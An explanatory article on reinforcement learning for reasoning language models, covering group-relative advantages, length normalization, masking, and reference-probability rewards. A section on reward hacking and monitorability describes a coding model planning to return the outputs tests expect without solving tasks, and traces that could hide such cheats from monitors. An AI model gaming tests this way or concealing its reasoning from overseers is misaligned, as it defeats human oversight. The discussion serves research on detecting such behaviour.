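# How reward is defined over reasoning and answers in reinforcement learning for language models

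## What is sampled, what is scored and what is updated

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. Developers build such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can score only the answer in each attempt or the working as well, and either way the training usually changes both.

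The practice grew out of prompting. In 2022, researchers found that language models wrote intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") and solved harder problems when the prompt included a few worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model that had learned to use its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning. In January 2025, two Chinese developers published their reward functions and update rules for similar models in *DeepSeek-R1* and *Kimi k1.5*.

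### The basic terms

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one, appends it to the text, and repeats. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) is the model itself. This environment is much simpler than a game's or a robot's because each action only adds a token to the text. In the standard setting, the score arrives once, for the finished sequence.

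In the notation of *Kimi k1.5*, a problem *x* comes with a reference answer *y\**. The policy samples a chain of thought *z*, called the trace, and then samples an answer *y* given *x* and *z*. A rollout is one trace together with its answer. A verifier checks whether *y* is correct, and the reward is the resulting number, in the simplest case 1 if *y* is correct and 0 if not.

The verifier depends on the subject. For mathematics, it can be a few lines of code. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model puts its answer in a marked box, and a program extracts the contents and compares them with the reference. For programming problems, the verifier runs test cases. Where the reference answer is free-form text, the Kimi team trained a model to predict whether an answer matches it. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes this kind of training from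 the older tuning on human preferences by what judges the output, which is a program in the first case and a learned model of people's preferences in the second. This distinction is less clear when the verifier is itself a model.

An answer-only reward is computed from *y* alone. A trace reward is any term computed from *z*, such as its length, its language or the scores a process reward model gives individual steps.

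### The usual order of training

Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's development. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of mostly web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines post-training as everything after that. Kimi k1.5's post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example responses; a warm-up, in which it was fine-tuned again on a small set of long, verified traces containing planning, checking and backtracking; and reinforcement learning.

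A warm-up is used because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already samples occasionally. Clay and colleagues showed this with a toy task that rewarded a model only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned the task after about 40 steps without visible progress, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. This limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards. By giving partial credit for near misses, Clay and colleagues could teach models behaviour that the models had almost no chance of sampling at the start.

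A capable enough base model can do without the warm-up. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its traces were hard to read, so DeepSeek restored the warm-up for R1, fine-tuning it on thousands of conversational traces. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) also found the warm-up helpful but not strictly necessary. Reinforcement learning raised their models' scores on a mathematics benchmark by more than three percentage points after a warm-up on long traces, but by almost nothing after a warm-up on short ones.

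By 2026 the order of training stages had become less fixed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then using more than ten of them as teachers for a single student. The student generates its own text and learns to match the teachers' token probabilities on it, which is called on-policy distillation. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on-policy distillation comes before reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, three of which had supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning and two of which had no reinforcement learning.

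### One problem, one training step

An example problem is "What is 17 × 24?", with the reference answer 408. DeepSeek prompted its R1-Zero model to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, so that a program could separate them. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, but four are enough for this example.

| Rollout | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
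| A | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +0.25 |
| B | 17 × 25 = 425; 425 − 17 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 398 | 398 | 0 | −0.75 |
| D | 17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58; 350 + 58 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +0.25 |

The verifier scores only the answer column. Subtracting the average reward, 0.75, from each reward gives the advantage, which measures how well a rollout did relative to the group. DeepSeek also divides by the group's standard deviation, which here makes the advantages about +0.58 and −1.73. R1-Zero's training also rewarded using the tags properly, but if all four rollouts do so, they all get the same bonus and the subtraction removes it.

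The update then changes the parameters to make the tokens of A, B and D more probable and the tokens of C less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of the trace, which the verifier did not check. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as a basic limitation of the method, since it assigns no direct credit or blame to individual steps.

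The example shows that the update can be crude. It pushes down all of C, including two correct multiplications, because of one mistake in the addition. A begins with the same two multiplications, but its upward push is only a third as strong, so on balance this step makes a correct opening less likely. This is due to chance in a small sample. Over many steps, an opening gains or loses probability according to how often it leads to a right answer compared with the alternatives. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each on 32 questions and 512 rollouts. If a question's rollouts are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

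In rollout D, both multiplications are wrong but the errors cancel, so the final answer is correct and the update strengthens the whole rollout. This is a false positive, a rollout rewarded as correct although its reasoning is wrong. The Kimi team tried to keep such cases rare by excluding multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, as well as any question whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without writing a reasoning trace.

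### Reward hacking and monitorability

Everything in D is accidental. But if a shortcut reliably earns reward, training will strengthen it. The result is reward hacking, where the model gets high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) attributes reward hacking to flaws in the learning objective.

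One example is training without reference answers, where some researchers reward a rollout when its answer agrees with the majority of the other rollouts, on the theory that the majority is usually right. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this general kind, which reward a model using its own outputs. Accuracy often rose at first and then fell sharply. Meanwhile the answers became less varied, until the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. Its rollouts then agreed perfectly, but their agreement no longer indicated that the answer was right.

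Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict properties of the model's behaviour. Suppose a coding model's trace contains a plan to return the outputs the tests expect without solving the task. A person or another model reading it can foresee the cheat, even if the finished code looks ordinary. If the same code follows a trace about something else, the trace gives the reader no warning of the cheat. Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o could monitor the traces of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for reward hacking in programming tasks.

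*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) measures two parts of monitorability, legibility and coverage. A trace is legible if a human can follow the reasoning, and it has coverage if it contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds that a monitor can still misjudge a trace that has both.

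### Three separate choices

In a training run, a developer can decide independently what is sampled, what is scored and what is updated. The common descriptions "rewarding the reasoning" and "rewarding only the outcome" each conflate these three decisions.

The policy does not always sample a reasoning trace. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has a mode that answers without one. In supervised fine-tuning, the traces come from a dataset, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one common recipe for open models is to imitate traces generated by a larger model. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the policy samples its own traces, so an answer's score carries some information about the trace that led to it.

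Some reward terms score the reasoning trace and others don't, and a single run can mix them. For general requests in R1's training, DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored safety on the reasoning as well. A third term measured the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. OpenAI took a stricter position on o1, holding that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor that reasoning. Developers also sometimes let the reward depend on the trace by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that around 8% of training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, were affected.

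The update usually applies to the trace's tokens, as in the multiplication example, whatever text the reward is based on. But a developer can mask some tokens, which means multiplying their contribution to the update by zero. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) masks the whole trace while training a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) masks only reasoning that a separate procedure has identified as unnecessary. Ye and colleagues masked the answer instead, so that the model could no longer raise its reward by directly making a popular answer more likely.

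| Reward reads | Update covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Trace and answer (the common case) | Correctness reward in *Kimi k1.5* |
| Answer only | Answer; trace tokens masked | De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues |
| Answer only | Trace; answer tokens masked | Ye and colleagues |
| Trace and answer | Trace and answer | Safety reward in *DeepSeek-R1* |

Masking the answer seems to have worked. Ye and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.25% across nine benchmarks with their method, compared with 41.42% for majority voting and 43.90% for training with real reference answers. But they also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward, so the gain over majority voting can't be attributed to masking alone.

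Masking the trace does not stop it from changing during training. In the moral-dilemma experiment, the average trace shrank from 392 to 265 words, while the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078. The update did not reward or punish the trace's tokens. It did penalize drift from the original model, including in the trace, but a pull back toward the starting point is unlikely to have shortened the trace by a third. More likely, the trace changed because the same parameters produce both the trace and the answer, so training the answer also affects the trace. When the reward depends only on the answer, such a change is called feedback spillover. In a comparison run without the mask, the traces grew by 47%. That run also applied its length penalty to the trace, and there was only one run of each kind, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

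## The standard objective and its gradient

In the multiplication example, the verifier read only the answers, yet the update changed the traces as well. The reason lies in the quantity that training maximizes. *Kimi k1.5* writes it like this:

maximize E[ r(x, y, y\*) ]

E is the average over the problems *x* and reference answers *y\** in the training set and, for each problem, over the traces *z* and answers *y* that the policy samples. Since *r* is either 1 or 0, the average for a single problem is the probability that the policy answers correctly.

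The trace is not an argument of *r*. Two rollouts with the same answer earn the same reward, whatever their traces contain. But the trace still affects the average, because the policy samples it first and the probabilities of the possible answers depend on it. Written out for one problem, the objective is

J = Σ π(z | x) · c(z), summed over all possible traces z

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the policy produces trace *z*, and c(z) is the probability that an answer sampled after *z* is correct. J depends on a trace only through these two probabilities, so an elegant derivation and a muddled one count equally if they lead to the right answer equally often.

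Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, starts from the same split into trace and answer but lets the reward depend on the whole rollout, which also covers trace rewards. The gradient has the same form in both cases, except for the number that multiplies it.

### The trace term and the answer term

To raise J, training needs its gradient, written ∇J, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. J is a sum over every possible trace and answer, far too many to list. The gradient therefore has to take the form of an average, which a program can estimate by sampling. A standard identity does this: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying it to every rollout gives

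∇J = E[ r · ∇log π(z, y | x) ]

The verifier does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the reward does not have to be differentiated. The verifier can therefore be any program that returns a number.

The probability of a rollout is the probability of its trace times the probability of its answer given that trace. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the gradient splits in two:

∇J = E[ r · ∇log π(z | x) ] + E[ r · ∇log π(y | x, z) ]

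The left average is the trace term and the right average is the answer term. The same reward multiplies both, even though the verifier computes it without the trace. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the same reward multiplies the term for every token in the rollout.

The trace term, averaged over answers, shifts probability toward traces with a high c(z). The answer term raises c(z) itself, making a correct answer more likely after whatever trace the policy wrote.

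In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from *r*, which can make individual gradient estimates much less noisy without changing their average. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the short proof that the average stays the same. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and a constant multiplied by that sum is still 0. The baseline may depend on the problem and on the text so far, but not on the token whose probability is changing. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong rollouts would contribute nothing to the gradient, and the policy would learn only from correct ones.

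### An example with two traces

Suppose a policy has only two possible traces for some problem. Trace A uses a sound method but is rarely sampled, and trace B uses a method that looks plausible but usually fails.

| Trace | Probability | Chance of a correct answer | Share of expected reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | +0.49 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.21 |

The expected reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. With that as the baseline, trace A has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.41 = +0.49 and trace B has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.41 = −0.21. The update makes A more likely and B less likely, although neither method was graded.

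The advantage of any single rollout is +0.59 if its answer is correct and −0.41 if it is wrong, whichever trace it contains. When B produces a correct answer, the update strengthens B just as much as it would have strengthened A. The preference for A appears only on average, because 90% of A's rollouts get +0.59 and only 20% of B's do.

To see what the trace term contributes, let the policy have three separate adjustable numbers: the log-odds of choosing A, the log-odds of a correct answer after A and the log-odds of a correct answer after B. The gradient of the expected reward is 0.147 for the choice of trace, 0.027 for answers after A and 0.112 for answers after B. One step along the gradient, with a step size of 1, gives these results:

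| | Before | All tokens updated | Trace tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of trace A | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.300 |
| Correct after A | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Correct after B | 0.200 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Expected reward | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.424 |

Leaving out the trace tokens removes about three fifths of the improvement. The shortfall can grow over a long run. If B contains a mistake that the answer nearly always repeats, training on the answer can't do much to raise B's expected reward above 0.2. With the trace probabilities frozen, the overall expected reward is then at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, while the full update can keep moving probability to A.

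A real model has no such separate numbers, so feedback spillover would still change the masked traces. But the reward would no longer steer that change toward traces that lead to correct answers.

Training routinely masks text that the policy did not write. When a model works as an agent, its rollouts also contain web pages, program output and other text from the environment. *ReSkill* (2026) computes gradients only for the agent's own tokens. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), which also trains agents, applies the update to the reasoning, the replies and the tool calls.

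### Estimating the gradient from a group

Outside toy examples, nobody knows c(z) or the expected reward, so trainers must estimate the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in earlier work, does this with a value model, a second network trained to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value model and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, as in the multiplication example.

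One argument for this is that a value model is usually about as large as the policy, so using one takes more memory and compute. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper in *Nature*, adds that the final reward is especially hard to predict partway through a long trace, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

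The Kimi team also hypothesizes that even a perfect value model could hinder the policy from learning to recover from errors. Suppose that one possible next step leads straight to the answer and another contains an error. A value model would rate the erroneous step lower, and the update would discourage it. But a trace that contains the error and a later correction can teach the policy how to recover, and a reward based only on the final answer credits the whole trace. The drawback is that the same update also reinforces the error.

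DeepSeek's own comparison is less one-sided than either argument. On a set of competition mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting of λ = 0.95, but came close to it at λ = 1. λ controls how much PPO relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. At λ = 1, PPO uses the actual final reward and keeps the value model only as a baseline. This result fits the view that predictions from unfinished traces were the weak point, and it suggests that GRPO's main advantage over a well-tuned PPO is that it is simpler and needs less compute.

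*DeepSeek-R1* gives the GRPO objective for one problem as

E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL ) ]

with

ρᵢ = π(oᵢ | x) / π₀(oᵢ | x)

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

G is the number of rollouts in the group, and oᵢ is the *i*-th rollout, including both its trace and its answer. Its reward is rᵢ and its advantage is Aᵢ. π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the slightly older copy that generated the rollouts.

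Generating text is slow, so trainers take several update steps on each large batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches. After the first update, π differs from π₀, and the ratio ρᵢ corrects for the difference. At the first step the ratio is 1, and the gradient of the main term is the average of Aᵢ · ∇log π(oᵢ | x). Apart from the division by the standard deviation, this is a group estimate of the policy gradient derived above.

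Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. A rollout with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once the ratio of its current probability to its probability under π₀ exceeds 1 + ε. A rollout with a negative advantage stops contributing when the ratio falls below 1 − ε. A common value of ε is 0.2. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used 10, which sets a very loose upper limit of 11 and no effective lower limit, since 1 − ε is −9 and a probability ratio can't be negative.

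The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight β. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 for R1 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed R1's drift without keeping it close to the original model.

If one of the four rollouts in a group is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct rollout's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong rollout's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. These are the advantages from the multiplication example with the signs reversed, and the rarer outcome again gets the one with the larger magnitude.

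A group with equal rewards still contributes nothing, since the reward gives no reason to prefer any of its rollouts to the others. (Its standard deviation is 0, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how the size of the update depends on the mix. For rewards of 0 and 1, the reward-driven part of a GRPO step on one problem equals

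σ · ( average ∇log π of the correct rollouts − average ∇log π of the wrong ones )

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for one correct in four and 0 for a unanimous group. So the quantity in the advantage's denominator also turns out to set the strength of the update.

Unanimous groups are common. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail every attempt in a group of eight about two-thirds of the time. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous but require more sampling.

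### The mirror-descent version in Kimi k1.5

*Kimi k1.5* reaches nearly the same update by another route. Training runs in rounds. In each one, the team samples rollouts from the current policy, π₀, and looks for a new policy π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y, y\*) ] − τ · KL(π, π₀)

The parameter τ sets the price of moving away from π₀. Mirror descent is the general name for methods that take each step by solving a small problem like this one, a gain minus a charge for distance. Here the small problem has an exact solution:

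π\*(y, z | x) = π₀(y, z | x) · exp( r(x, y, y\*) / τ ) / Z

The solution multiplies the old probabilities of correct rollouts by exp(1/τ), leaves those of wrong rollouts unchanged, and then divides them all by Z so that they sum to 1. In the two-trace example with τ = 1, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.41 to 0.65. The probability of trace A also rises, from 0.30 to 0.45, even though the multiplier depends only on the answer.

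A smaller τ favours correct rollouts more strongly, but A's share never reaches 100%. As τ approaches zero, only correct rollouts remain, in the same proportions as under π₀. A's share of those is 0.27 / 0.41, or 66%, and the other 34% are B's lucky successes. Xu derives this same target distribution from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique for models with unobserved variables, and uses it in each round of training. In both cases, a single round cannot distinguish a sound success from a lucky one. Only further sampling can, because B continues to fail more often than A.

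A trainer can't set a neural network's probabilities directly, so the Kimi team turns the solution into a loss. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an equation that holds for every single rollout:

r − τ log Z = τ log( π\*(y, z | x) / π₀(y, z | x) )

The loss puts the trainable policy π in place of π\* and squares the remaining gap:

L = E[ ( r − τ log Z − τ log( π(y, z | x) / π₀(y, z | x) ) )² ]

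In the example, the loss is 0 when each correct rollout is 1.59 times as likely as before and each wrong one is 0.59 times as likely. Because the equation must hold for each rollout separately, the team can train on samples from π₀ without GRPO's ratio correction.

Z is a sum over all possible rollouts, so it too needs an estimate. The team found that the mean reward of the sampled group, r̄, works well in place of τ log Z. The two agree when τ is large. For *k* rollouts, the resulting update direction is

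(1/k) Σⱼ [ (rⱼ − r̄) · ∇log π(yⱼ, zⱼ | x) − (τ/2) · ∇( log( π(yⱼ, zⱼ | x) / π₀(yⱼ, zⱼ | x) ) )² ]

The term with rⱼ − r̄ is the policy gradient with the group's mean reward as its baseline, and the squared term pulls π back toward π₀. At the end of each round, π becomes the new π₀, and the team resets the optimizer because the next round is a new optimization problem.

Unlike GRPO, this formula does not divide by the standard deviation. It also sums the log-probabilities of all tokens in the rollout without dividing by length. Kimi k1.5 controlled length with a separate length reward.

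### Dividing by length

*DeepSeek-R1* writes its objective for whole rollouts, but *DeepSeekMath* had written GRPO token by token. In that version each token has its own ratio, and the formula averages over the tokens of a rollout before averaging over rollouts:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ( clipped term for token t of rollout i )

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the rollout. The gradient derived earlier is a sum over tokens with no 1/|oᵢ| factor. Dividing by |oᵢ| changes the relative weight of tokens when rollouts differ in length. The table below gives the weight on each token for the group with one correct answer in four, scaled so that a token in the shortest wrong rollout gets −1.

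| Rollout | Tokens | Weight per token, dividing by own length | Weight per token, dividing by a shared number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | +3 | +3 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | −0.25 | −1 |

All three wrong rollouts have the same advantage, but each token of the longest gets only a quarter of the penalty that each token of the shortest gets. The update therefore favours long wrong rollouts over short ones. It also favours short correct rollouts over long ones, because a short rollout's credit is divided among fewer tokens.

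Liu and colleagues pointed this out in March 2025, when many researchers took the growing length of R1-Zero's traces as a sign of deeper reasoning. They proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the rollout's own length, and no longer divides by the standard deviation. They trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with both methods. Rollouts grew longer under both as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this further growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on benchmark problems were substantially shorter. A Llama model with extra mathematics training showed a similar difference in length.

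So only part of the growth in such runs comes from the loss formula. It is hard to tell how much of R1-Zero's growth had this cause, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, and published formulas do not always match the code. PPO's formula does not divide by length either, but Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations and found that all five divided by the rollout's length. They suspect this habit comes from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of the same fixed length and averaging over it does no harm.

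*RL in Name Only* (2025) provides further evidence by comparing two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method. The version trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than the one trained only on correct responses. This is what we would expect if weak penalties on long failures cause the growth, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

The bias can also shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length amplified their credit and pushed the model to list too few objects. The direction of the bias depends on whether short successes or long failures dominate the batch.

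*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes a different correction by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token in a group has the same weight for a given advantage. The team argued that the original averaging gave too little influence both to good reasoning in long rollouts and to the penalties on long rollouts full of gibberish and repetition. Their runs with the original averaging showed an unhealthy rise in length and randomness.

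DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight tokens within a group in the same proportions, shown in the table's last column, but they differ between groups. If every rollout for one problem is ten times as long as every rollout for another, DAPO gives each token in the longer rollouts a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter ones, while Dr. GRPO gives both the same weight. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which is the only kind of divisor that keeps the proportions of the gradient derived above.

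DAPO also deals with unanimous groups through dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing new problems until every group in the batch has both correct and wrong answers. The team added its changes one at a time to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Three changes to clipping and the handling of overlong rollouts raised the score to 41%, the new averaging raised it to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Because each change was added on top of the earlier ones, these gains do not measure what each would do alone. Still, the averaging added little accuracy here, and the team valued it mainly for stability and healthier growth in response length.

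Dr. GRPO's other change, dropping the standard deviation, is less clearly a correction. Liu and colleagues object that dividing by it gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and Bay and Yearick confirm the effect exactly. The strength of the update is σ with the division and σ² without it, so a group with one success in 16 gets 48% of the update of an evenly split group with the division, and 23% without it. But extra weight on hard problems can be useful. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO kept improving on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. The division also changes the objective, since in large groups GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate *p*.

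### What newer recipes use

Later recipes keep the group baseline but differ in how they average. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) drops the standard deviation but still divides by each rollout's length. Its reward for reasoning tasks includes a length penalty, which may counteract the bias toward long failures. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) builds on DAPO's averaging and dynamic sampling.

*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* averages over tokens, then over conversations, then over groups, so that long conversations and heavily sampled tasks do not dominate. With a shared denominator, the wrong rollout of 4,000 tokens in the table above has four times the total weight of the wrong rollout of 1,000. The trade-off is that a trainer cannot weight both tokens and rollouts equally when rollouts differ in length.

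| Recipe | Trained for | Token losses divided by |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | General use | The rollout's own length |
| *Yuan3.0 Flash* | Business use | The group's total tokens |
| *ReSkill* | Agent tasks | The number of the agent's own tokens in the rollout |
| *Falcon Perception-HD* | Finding objects in images | A constant |
| *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* | Agent tasks | The conversation's own length |

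*λ-GRPO* (2025) calls the weightings in GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO heuristic and makes the preference among tokens learnable. Other objectives change the reward, for example by using the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer.

The KL penalty has become optional. *DAPO* drops it because a reasoning model is supposed to move far from its starting point. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps it but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. It also corrects the usual estimate of the penalty, which could give enormous weight to tokens that were much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model.

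Trainers have also revised the ratio between the new and old policies. The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the rollout becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead, which in this example is 1.01. This divides the log of the ratio by the rollout's length to keep the ratio on a usable scale, and is separate from dividing the loss by length. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) uses GSPO to train a detector of faked faces, on the grounds that a reward for the whole output calls for a ratio over the whole output.

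Another method, CISPO, limits the ratio but lets every token contribute to the gradient, whereas in GRPO a token whose ratio has moved too far drops out of the update. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a training system for Google's TPU chips, writes the CISPO objective as the clipped ratio, treated as a constant, times the advantage times log π. Xu's method omits both the ratio and the clipping. On hard mathematics problems, it scored 0.742 against GRPO's 0.730 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.808 against 0.816 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

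The largest comparison of these choices is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to each run's accuracy and extrapolated it to estimate how quickly a method improves and where it levels off. In early tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO's averaging method had the highest ceiling of the three they tried. It made little difference whether they divided by the problem's standard deviation, the whole batch's, or not at all. GSPO and CISPO beat DAPO's clipped loss by a wide margin, and leaving unanimous groups out of the loss also helped.

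They then combined the best options and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Most of these runs levelled off near the same accuracy and differed mainly in how much compute they needed to get there. Even going back from CISPO to DAPO's loss reduced efficiency more than final accuracy. The choice of denominator therefore seems to have only a secondary effect on accuracy. This does not conflict with what Liu and colleagues found about length, because Khatri and colleagues compared accuracy, and their runs cut off overlong traces by inserting a prompt to stop and answer. That made the runs poorly suited to detecting wrong answers that grow without limit.

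## Rewarding the probability of the right answer

When a verifier scores a sampled answer, part of the reward is luck. In the example with two traces, trace A leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, so one in ten of its rollouts earns nothing despite the sound method. A trainer who has a reference answer can remove this luck. The policy writes a trace and stops. The software then appends *y\** where the policy's own answer would have gone, and one pass through the network gives the probability of each token of *y\**. Their product is the probability that the policy would have answered *y\** after that trace:

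s(z) = π(y\* | x, z)

This number can serve as the reward. It is quick to compute because the network processes all the tokens of *y\** at once instead of generating them one by one. It also needs no verifier, which is its main advantage in subjects like law, medicine or chemistry, where a short program often can't tell whether a free-form answer is right. s(z) is technically a trace reward, since it depends on the trace and not on a sampled answer, but it measures only how likely the trace makes *y\**.

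### The trace as a hidden variable

A typical training set records problems and reference answers but not the reasoning that connects them. Statisticians call an unrecorded quantity like this a hidden (or latent) variable, and they handle it by summing over every value it could have taken. The marginal probability of *y\** is

p = Σ π(z | x) · s(z), summed over all possible traces z

Three papers build different objectives from these quantities. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which maximizes *p*. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduces TRICE, which maximizes log *p*. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEPO, which maximizes the average of log s(z).

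In the two-trace example, the policy samples A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. If *y\** is the only correct answer, s(A) is 0.9 and s(B) is 0.2.

| Method | Objective for one problem | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | p = E[ s(z) ] | 0.41 |
| TRICE | log p = log E[ s(z) ] | −0.89 |
| JEPO | E[ log s(z) ] | −1.16 |

### VeriFree and the expected probability

Each term of *p* is a product, so it changes both when the probability of the trace changes and when s(z) changes. Applying the product rule and the identity used for the policy gradient gives

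∇p = E[ s(z) · ( ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y\* | x, z) ) ]

The trace term is an ordinary policy gradient with s(z) as the reward. The answer term is supervised learning on the reference answer, weighted by that answer's probability given the trace.

If *y\** is the only correct answer and the verifier requires an exact match, s(z) equals c(z), the chance of a correct answer after trace *z*. The expected reward and average gradient are then the same as with answer-only reward. With a sampled answer, the gradient estimate varies with both the trace and the answer sampled after it. VeriFree averages over the answers exactly, so only the variation between traces remains. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellization, and it never increases the variance. In the example, the variance of the reward falls from 0.242 to 0.103. The reduction is smaller when traces end by stating their answer, because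 s(z) is then already close to 0 or 1.

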